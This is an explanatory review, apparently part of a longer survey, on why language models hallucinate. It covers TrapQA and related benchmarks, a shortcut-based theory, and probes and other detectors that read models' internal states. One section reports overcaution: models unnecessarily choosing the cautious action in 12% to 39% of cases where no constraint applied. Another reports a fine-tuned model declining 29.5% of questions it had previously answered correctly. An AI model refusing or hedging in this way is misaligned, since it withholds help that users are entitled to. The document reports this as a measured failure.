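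For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Screening by ChatGPT and a final proofreading left 2,925 questions. Each has two versions, one with only the two names and one with both full profiles. The models could not search the web for either version.

TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions in which a tempting action would defeat the purpose. The researchers took tempting associations from Small World of Words, a large survey of word associations. GPT turned them into scenarios using eight templates, Claude proofread the results, and the researchers removed weak items by hand. In one scenario, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk. At least one model recommended walking.

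### Errors despite known facts

The table shows the results on the scientist questions. The last two columns give the share of questions where the model answered both fact questions correctly, and its error rate on the main question in those cases.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Both facts right | Errors when both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
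| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 86.26% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 79.28% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 97.13% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 97.74% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 87.04% | 6.25% |

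With low thinking, Claude got both facts right on 2,233 questions but still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of them. Those 424 made up about 61% of its 699 errors. Claude got just one fact right in another 266 errors and neither in the remaining 9.

The 61% figure can mislead because it depends on how much a model knows. For Gemini it is about 80%, but only because Gemini got nearly all the facts right. Its error rate on those questions was between 2% and 3%, compared with 19% for Claude with low thinking. Missing facts still matter, since Claude's error rate on the main question rose to 40% when it got at least one fact wrong.

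Some of the correct answers to the fact questions must be lucky guesses, since each question needs only a yes or no. But a model that guessed both answers would get both wrong about as often as both right, and Claude got both wrong on only 25 questions. Guessing both therefore can't account for many of the 2,233. It is harder to rule out that Claude sometimes knew one fact and guessed the other.

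A bigger problem is that the fact questions cover only the decisive fact. To choose Witten, a model also needs to have learned that he gave the Gibbs Lecture and belongs to the Royal Society. If it has both of these facts wrong, it might choose Einstein as the closer match despite answering both Nobel questions correctly. The error would then come from missing facts rather than a failure to use known ones. The near-perfect scores with profiles don't rule this out, because the profiles supply these other facts too.

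On the other hand, one fact can be enough, since anyone who knows that Einstein won the Nobel Prize can rule him out without knowing about Witten. In 62 of its errors outside the 424, Claude had the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate, so some of those may also be deployment failures. In all eight settings, models made more errors when they lacked the fact about the wrong candidate than when they lacked the one about the right candidate.

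Gemini's low error rate may be misleading because Gemini wrote the questions. Hu and colleagues advise against ranking Gemini against the other models, and base their conclusion on the finding that all four model families made errors even when they had the relevant facts. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the error rates describe an earlier generation.

### More thinking helped some models

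Claude's errors fell from 699 to 182 with high thinking, and DeepSeek's fell from 1,089 to 309 with reasoning turned on. GPT-5.2's errors fell only from 344 to 300. Gemini's rose from 73 to 92, a difference small enough to be chance.

With high thinking, the errors Claude made despite knowing both facts fell by 84%, from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell by 58%, from 275 to 116. This is consistent with thinking mainly helping a model apply what it has learned. But Claude also answered more of the fact questions correctly with high thinking, so thinking seems to help it retrieve facts as well. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because the set of questions for which Claude got both facts right changed between the settings.

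### Everyday constraints

On the everyday questions, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model chose the wrong action 36.4% of the time, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models chose wrongly. The set has no separate fact questions, so it doesn't directly test what the models know. But a leading model very likely knows that a mechanic can't inspect a tractor that isn't there.

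In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined this question. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite calculation. They kept requests that a strong model had failed, so the scores are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time.

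Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then went along with the request. When Wu and colleagues asked four models about the underlying fact in these cases, without the surrounding task, each answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This accuracy is not very surprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their original answers. The researchers did not retest the cases where a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses.

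A model can also answer correctly without using the relevant fact. If it always recommends driving, it will correctly say to drive to a car wash without using the fact that the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore paired each question with a nearly identical one in which the constraint no longer applies. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

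On 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action almost every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't. Across ten models, 12% to 39% of choices were unnecessarily cautious when the constraint didn't apply, compared with 10% for human raters. Hu and colleagues did not score their everyday questions in such pairs, so some of the correct answers may come from general caution.

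Simple changes to the prompt may not reliably help. Wu and colleagues found that models avoided many more traps when told to check whether a task was feasible. But when Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell when a constraint applied.

### The shortcut theory

Hu and colleagues explain both halves of TrapQA with a single mathematical model. A prompt contains keys, which are features that hint at what the user wants, such as "50 meters" or "car wash". Each key can call up a task, such as choosing how to travel a given distance. A key and a task together make a path to an answer. For a prompt z and an answer y,

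P(y | z) = sum over all paths of P(path | z) × P(y | z, path)

The probability of an answer is therefore an average over the paths, weighted by how strongly the model favors each path given the prompt.

The model can fail at either step. It may pick the wrong key, as when it treats a trip to the car wash as a question about distance, or it may pick a relevant key but retrieve the wrong task. For example, "did not formulate special relativity" rules Einstein out, but special relativity is so closely associated with him that a model may choose him anyway.

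Write π(path) for how often a key and its task occur together in the training text. Suppose that one path leads to the right answer and that a more common one, the shortcut, leads to a wrong answer. The main theorem is

P(wrong | z) / P(right | z) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct path)] × [P(wrong | z, shortcut) / P(right | z, correct path)] ≳ 1

The symbol ≳ means "at least, approximately". The second bracket compares how reliably each path leads to its own answer, and the theory assumes this ratio is at least 1. If the shortcut is five times as common in training and both paths are equally reliable, the wrong answer is about five times as likely as the right one, or roughly 83% to 17%.

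Another theorem concerns inference loss, the distance between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal reasoner. The distance used is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible answers. The bound is

inference loss ≥ ½ × (γ + γ*)

where γ is the model's margin in favor of the wrong answer and γ* is the ideal reasoner's margin in favor of the right one. In the example, γ is about 0.67. If the ideal reasoner is certain, γ* is 1, and the loss is at least 0.83. This bound holds whatever made the model prefer the wrong answer, so it adds nothing to the case that training frequency is the cause.

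### Does the prompt shift the odds?

The argument depends on the first theorem, which makes the strong assumption that once the two candidates are given, the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between them. It makes the same assumption about the tasks. The conclusion then follows almost directly, because only the training frequencies can decide the answer, and the shortcut is by definition the more frequent path.

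TrapQA's results make the assumption hard to believe if it is taken literally. It would mean that a model would choose between Einstein and Witten in the same way even if the description said that the person *had* won the Nobel Prize. The models chose the right scientist on 63% to 97.5% of the questions, so frequency would have to favor the right candidate most of the time. Adding the profiles also removed nearly all the errors, although it changed only the prompt.

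Hu and colleagues think the assumption applies to cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned to weigh one against the other. They also prove a looser result, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut then still wins if it was more than B² times as common in training, or more than nine times if B is 3.

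The looser version is much more plausible, but nobody has measured B or the training frequencies for these models, so we can't use it to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

Li and colleagues approximated the effect of the prompt by comparing the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Needing the car at the destination shifted the odds towards driving in every model, by a factor of about 7 in the least affected and about 24,000 in the most affected.

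So the prompt clearly shifted the odds, but the short distance had a stronger effect, so six of the seven models still favored walking to a car wash 100 meters away. They began to favor driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. This fits the looser theorem well and contradicts the strict assumption, at least for this kind of question. It doesn't show that the preference for walking came from training frequency, which Li and colleagues did not measure either.

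### Fame doesn't explain the errors

If frequent associations cause the errors, models may be choosing the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues tested this with a fame score that combines the length of each person's Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links.

Contrary to that expectation, all eight settings had lower error rates when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. With low thinking, Claude's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. When models got exactly one of the two facts right, and so had more reason to fall back on fame, they chose the more famous scientist no more than half the time.

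One likely reason is that models know more about famous people, and this makes a famous wrong candidate easier to rule out.

Hu and colleagues reply that the shortcut is a specific association, such as the one between a scientist and a particular university or award, rather than a general preference for famous names. This is reasonable, and it fits McKenna and colleagues' finding that models use names to look up remembered statements. But Hu and colleagues measured only one proxy for frequency, which did not behave as a simple version of the theory would predict, and they did not measure the specific associations. A direct test would take a model whose training text is public and count how often each scientist's name appears in that text with the relevant award or university.

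Some errors do seem to have a common source. The models got the same 10 questions wrong in all eight settings, far more than expected if the errors were independent. In one of them, the model has to choose between Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold on the basis of an award. Strong associations shared by all the models could explain the overlap, but so could a few mistakes in the answer key.

### Why these errors are hard to detect

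A model that invents a birthday may give a different date each time it is asked, and that inconsistency is a warning sign. Hu and colleagues tested whether similar signals reveal errors in the answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave to the scientist questions.

Three detectors based on the model's uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.528 to 0.580, little better than guessing. Three that read its internal activity reached 0.569 to 0.657. On the questions where the model had both facts, the best of these rose to 0.730, so the model's internal activity may carry a little more information about unused facts than about missing ones.

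A contrastive version of MiniCheck, a program that checks claims against documents, scored 0.987. It was given both scientists' full profiles, which contain the information needed to work out the answer, so comparing it with the other detectors is not fair. Its score mostly confirms that the errors are easy to recognize with the facts at hand. The other detectors' low scores suggest that the model often makes these errors consistently, as expected if a strong association misled it. But these scores come from tests on one small model, and errors by Claude or GPT might be easier or harder to detect.

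The larger models' stated confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model reported an average confidence of 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. Claude with low thinking did somewhat better, averaging 72 for right answers and 62 for wrong ones.

### Stored facts that models can't recall

TrapQA counts a fact as missing if the model gets a direct question about it wrong. But the model may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tries to separate these two cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

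The test for whether a model has stored a fact is to give it the passage that leads up to the fact and see whether it can complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The test for whether it can recall the fact is to ask it four questions without the passage. Two are in the original direction, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?", and two are in reverse, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

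By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had stored but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Failures of recall made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

The gap between storage and recall is partly due to how they are defined, since a model needs to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall tests. The passage might also help the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

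The comparison between rare and popular facts avoids most of this problem, because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. So a model may get an obscure fact wrong even though its training data covered it. This doesn't conflict with Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in training, because facts from Wikipedia often appear in many other places.

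### How sure can one be that a model knows something?

The share of errors that count as deployment failures depends on how strict the test of knowledge is. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models and counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly six times out of six. They then asked these questions again with a different prompt, and the models got 4% to 14% wrong, even when the new prompt was harmless. When one prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

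Simhi and colleagues also checked their classification by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards the activity seen with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ inside the model, although most errors on known questions remained.

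Different models also tended to fail on different questions, even when they had all learned the answers. Since models are trained on broadly similar web text, this suggests that how often a fact appears in the training data does not fully explain the failures.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more lenient test. It counts knowledge as accessible if the model correctly answers any rewording of the question, under any of several instructions and sampling settings. Trying more rewordings can therefore only move an error from "inaccessible" to "accessible". The classification stabilizes after about ten rewordings, but one lucky answer is enough to change it. Two of the models tested answered the typical "accessible" question correctly only 13% to 17% of the time.

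Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can prove a fact is absent. A model that fails on every rewording may never have learned the fact, or may have stored it in a way that none of the questions retrieve. Researchers have to look at the model's internal activity to tell these two cases apart.

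## Can a hallucination be read from a model's internal state?

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe called SAPLMA to predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true. It was an influential early detector, and researchers still compare new ones with it.

It is still an open question whether probes detect truth, though the title of that paper implies an answer. A probe may predict errors well by detecting something else, such as how rare a name is.

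### Building a probe

A simple probe takes five steps to build:

1. Collect answers. Researchers put several thousand questions to a model and save what it writes, or they take a dataset that comes with right and wrong answers.
2. Label each answer as right or wrong, usually by having another language model compare it with a reference answer.
3. Choose a token and a layer, and save the hidden state h found there.
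4. Fit the probe, so that it gives high scores to the wrong answers and low scores to the right ones.
5. Test it on answers that played no part in the fitting, and calculate its AUROC.

The choice of token affects what the probe can detect. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, compares two positions at every layer. A probe at the last token of the prompt can only detect signs that an error is coming, while a probe at the last token of the answer can also use what the model wrote. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, got better results from the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Paris" in "The capital is Paris, of course".

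The standard formula for the fourth step is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the total, x, into a probability of error. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88.

A probe with about 4,000 weights and only a few thousand training examples can easily fit chance patterns in the data, so training usually penalizes large weights. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested a probe with this penalty on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.952, and it matched or beat twelve more complex designs. The best layer was the 14th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the 16th of 32 in Mistral-7B and the 18th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

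Lee and colleagues also subtracted the average hidden state of the right answers from that of the wrong ones, which gives a single direction. Scoring answers along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing it from the hidden states cut the probe's AUROC to 0.499, which is chance level. This drop is largely expected, because removing the direction makes the two averages equal and leaves a probe of this kind with almost no difference to detect, and it doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction.

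### Three other signals

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. Researchers ask the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If five answers all amount to "Paris", the entropy is 0. If they give five different birthdays, it is log 5, or about 1.61.

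Measuring semantic entropy requires generating several answers, which is slow, so some researchers train a probe to predict the entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. Training the probe doesn't require anyone to label answers as right or wrong.

Low entropy shows that a model's answers are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was shown a picture of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and answered "colon" in eight of ten attempts. A detector that looks for contradictions between attempts scored the answer only 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it missed the error.

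Attention-based measures use the weights that determine how much information a token takes from each earlier one. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a detector can add up the attention from the last token to "Barack Obama". The idea is that a model retrieving a fact about Obama has to move information from his name, while one making up an answer may not. Another measure, attention entropy, is high when a token spreads its attention evenly.

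The third signal is how the model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. To measure it, researchers apply the model's last step, the conversion into token probabilities, to earlier layers too, a technique called the logit lens. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, apply it to three things in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward part, and the residual stream. For each one they calculate

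H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is low if the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and high if it is spread over many. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this gives 84 numbers per answer instead of thousands, and a small classifier uses them to predict errors. Yang and colleagues found that all three sets of entropies helped.

### How the methods compare

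Published scores for these methods often come from different models and datasets. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same answers, which four open models wrote for 17 datasets. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own token probabilities, and doesn't require hidden states. Stated confidence requires only the text.

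| Task | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy probe | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Summarization | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Science problems | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
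| Code | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

SAPLMA does well here, but perplexity comes within about 0.05 of it in four of the eight rows and slightly beats it on multilingual reading. SAPLMA also had the advantage of being trained on labeled answers from the datasets used to test it, whereas perplexity needs no training.

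In some cases simpler methods beat every white-box detector. On summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, a check for contradictions between sampled answers scored 0.70, while the best white-box method scored 0.62. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.77, slightly above SAPLMA's 0.75. Averaged over all tasks for Llama-3.2-3B, white-box methods scored 0.659, probability-based methods 0.665 and text-only methods 0.661. The white-box average includes some weak methods, but the best white-box method reached 0.75.

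The probe trained to predict semantic entropy beat semantic entropy itself by a surprisingly large margin. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy, and a probe trained on many such estimates may average out the noise. But with Llama-3.2-3B the two tied at 0.66 on question answering, so the advantage isn't reliable.

### Supplied answers inflate the scores

OpenHalDet doesn't include TriLens. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, TriLens scored between 0.81 and 0.94 and outscored six other detectors in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. One of the six, ICR Probe, scored 0.74 to 0.84 in those tests but only 0.58 to 0.61 on question answering in OpenHalDet. Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing detector scores across benchmarks because the errors, the labels and the unit being judged may all differ.

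One likely cause of the gap is who wrote the answers. Yang and colleagues seem to have tested at least partly on answers that came with the datasets, whereas the models in OpenHalDet wrote their own. A model will often assign a low probability to a wrong answer written by someone else, and its entropy will rise, but it usually gave a high probability to a wrong answer it wrote itself.

The wording of supplied answers can also reveal which ones are wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined HaluEval, a popular benchmark that supplies both right and wrong answers. A baseline that compares only the words in the answers, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. Their own probe scored 0.96 on the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

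Some very high scores are hard to interpret. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes that score at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering section. Attention entropy in the network's first block scores 0.87 to 0.94 on the same section. Little factual retrieval can have happened that early, so this signal more likely comes from the wording.

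Lee and colleagues' 0.952 also comes from supplied answers. Answer length can't explain the result, since length alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61, but other differences in wording might. Servedio et al. (2025) likewise object that much of the evidence for truth signals comes from unrealistic synthetic data. OpenHalDet avoids the problem, and SAPLMA still scored 0.74 to 0.81 on its question answering, so the signal seems real but weaker than the highest scores suggest.

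### Moving to a new subject

A probe that detects hallucinations in answers to trivia questions may fail on medical questions. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes generalized only between tasks that require similar skills, which is evidence against a single truth signal shared by all tasks.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to make probes less dependent on the subject. They suspected that much of an answer's hidden state reflects what the question is about. Their method, QAOD, takes the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and the one at the end of the answer, h_A, and removes from the answer the part that points in the same direction as the question:

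v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] h_Q

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with h_Q = (2, 0) for the question and h_A = (3, 4) for the answer. The part of h_A that lies along h_Q is (3, 0), so QAOD removes it and keeps (0, 4). It does this at several layers, selects the most informative numbers and trains a classifier on them.

Yao and colleagues trained probes on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table compares these probes with probes trained on BioASQ itself.

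| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | QAOD, trained on BioASQ | QAOD, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA lost most of its advantage over guessing when the subject changed, while QAOD lost very little. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single run on one new subject.

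The projection explains only part of the improvement. For Qwen3-14B, a version of QAOD that selected layers and numbers in the same way but skipped the projection scored 0.66, so about half of the rise from 0.55 to 0.77 came from the other changes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than half of the rise came from them.

Yao and colleagues also trained a probe on the question's hidden states alone. It scored 0.71 and 0.73 on BioASQ for the two Qwen models, better than the probe that used only the answer. It can't have been detecting whether the answer was true, because it had no information about the answer.

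### What does a probe detect?

A question-only probe could detect how difficult the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's hidden states and others used a different model's. The two kinds did about equally well on standard tests. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, a probe's high score on a standard test is poor evidence that a model has special access to what it knows.

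Probes can also depend on the form of a sentence. In 2024, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested SAPLMA on negated statements. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), negating the sentences was enough to reduce SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. A probe that detected truth should classify "Paris is not in France" as false as easily as it does "Paris is in Spain".

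Another possible shortcut is position in the text, though the best evidence for this comes from vision-language models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that caption images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. These errors tend to come late in a caption. A detector that used only the word's position had an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best of five white-box detectors.

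Chen and colleagues tested whether the white-box detectors relied on an object's position in the caption. They either deleted the sentences before the object, which moved it closer to the start, or replaced them with uninformative text, which kept it roughly where it was. In one model, position accounted for about 20%, 67%, 93% and 98% of the drop in four detectors' scores, and the two highest figures were for detectors that add up attention weights. The fifth detector doesn't use the caption's text, so moving the object had no effect on it. Probes on long text answers may have a similar weakness, but this experiment didn't test them.

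### Truth or recall?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to the idea that models "know" when they are wrong. It argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling information about the subject, not whether that information is true.

Their example is the association between Barack Obama and Chicago, which gives the right answer to "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and the wrong one to "Barack Obama was born in the city of". If the model uses the same association for both, its hidden states may look much the same. A made-up birthplace for an obscure person should look different, because the model has little to recall.

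To test this, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B to complete 12,293 such sentences. It got 3,506 right. For each error, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers (1,406 errors), and an unassociated hallucination otherwise (7,381 errors). They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind from correct answers.

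| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The way they sorted the errors guarantees some of this gap. They classed errors as unassociated when the model depended little on the name, so a probe can find these errors by detecting that low dependence. But this objection partly supports their argument, because a probe that detected truth would have worked on both kinds of error however they were sorted. A score of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the results don't rule out a weak truth signal.

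Associated errors made up 16% of all errors and about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects. They may be more common in larger models, which have more to recall. This would fit the low scores that *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports for detectors on TrapQA's scientist questions.

The difference also affected how well the model learned to decline questions. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned it to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

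Orgad and colleagues, however, conclude that models do encode information about the truth of their outputs, even if this information differs from skill to skill. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, found evidence for both views in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They used 50 labeled questions to calculate the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers, then used that difference to judge other answers.

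On three tests of knowledge and science, this direction scored 3.4 to 26.0 points lower than the model's own output in all 36 combinations of model and test. It seemed to reflect the answer the model had already selected rather than any hidden knowledge. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, it scored higher than the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points.

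Most of that advantage remained when Armstrong and colleagues calculated the direction from the answers alone. It also carried over to ordinary true and false statements, which makes quirks in TruthfulQA's wording a less likely explanation. They conclude that the hidden states contain some information about whether the text of an answer is true. The advantage vanished in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models, whose output performed as well as the direction.

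These results may be compatible with Cheang and colleagues'. A small model could respond differently to "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Obama was born in Honolulu" when it reads them as finished statements, yet show no sign of error while it retrieves "Chicago". Testing both signals on the same errors would help settle this. Either way, the evidence from probes is only predictive.

### Most alarms can be false

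A detector with a respectable AUROC can still flag more correct answers than wrong ones if errors are uncommon. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 270 correct ones, so only about 23% of the flagged answers are wrong. If half the answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 400 wrong answers and 150 correct ones, and about 73% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

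AUROC is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be on a model that is usually right.

The rates in the example are realistic. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector that caught 66% to 88% of errors on three datasets while wrongly flagging at most 30% of correct answers. The detector monitors how a model's answer changes during generation rather than probing hidden states, but the same arithmetic applies.

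A 23% success rate may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a quick search for the fact, but not if a doctor has to review every case. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the detector to miss more errors.

### Closed weights

Almost none of this research covers the leading commercial models. Companies that keep their weights private give customers the text and sometimes token probabilities, but no hidden states. Outside researchers can therefore measure semantic entropy, but they can't build a probe, apply TriLens or repeat any probing the companies do on their own models. Cheang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both name this as a limitation of their work.

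The four main models in OpenHalDet have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest in PARALLAX has 72 billion. Results from these models may not apply to much larger ones, especially since Armstrong and colleagues saw one effect disappear at 14 billion parameters.

A partial workaround is to have a second, open model read the closed model's answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this on answers that should be based on supplied documents. Probes on the second model's hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 without access to the models that wrote the answers. But on answers from two models that were wrong only about 10% of the time, F1 fell to about 0.40, much as the example of the 1,000 answers would suggest.

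Such a probe can help catch unsupported answers, but it is much less useful for explaining them, because it reads the hidden states of a model that didn't generate those answers.

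## Which internal steps produce a false answer?

Probes can predict that an answer is wrong, but to find the step that made it wrong, researchers have to intervene inside the model.

### Activation patching

The usual method is activation patching, in which researchers copy a piece of internal activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The experiment needs three runs (the numbers are invented):

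1. Run the model normally and save its hidden states. It gives "basketball" a probability of 0.80.
2. Corrupt the subject, either by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Michael Jordan" or by swapping in an unfamiliar name. The probability of "basketball" falls to 0.10.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one hidden state from the normal run, such as the one for "Jordan" at layer 8. The probability rises to 0.59.

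The effect of that state is

effect = P(right answer | subject corrupted, one state restored) − P(right answer | subject corrupted)

which is 0.59 − 0.10 = 0.49. The corruption cost the right answer 0.70 of probability, so this one state recovers 70% of the loss. If restoring the state for "sport" at the same layer raised the probability only to 0.12, it would recover about 3%. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information about Jordan matters.

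If restoring a state has a large effect, later layers can use the information in that state, but the information may have originated elsewhere. For example, restoring the last token's state after the final layer always fully recovers the original output, because the model computes its output from that state alone.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used patching on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They corrupted the prompt by changing the name and measured the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers instead of a probability. In the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, early attention heads gather the parts of a name onto its last token, and later heads copy relevant facts from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

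### Two ways for recall to fail

If recall works this way, it could fail in at least two places. The model might retrieve too little about the subject, or it might retrieve the right fact and then select the wrong one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for both failures in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, three older open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with a single right answer.

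They sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward layer at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they assumed that the model had retrieved it, and they classed the error as a failure to select it. Otherwise, they classed the error as a failure to retrieve enough about the subject.

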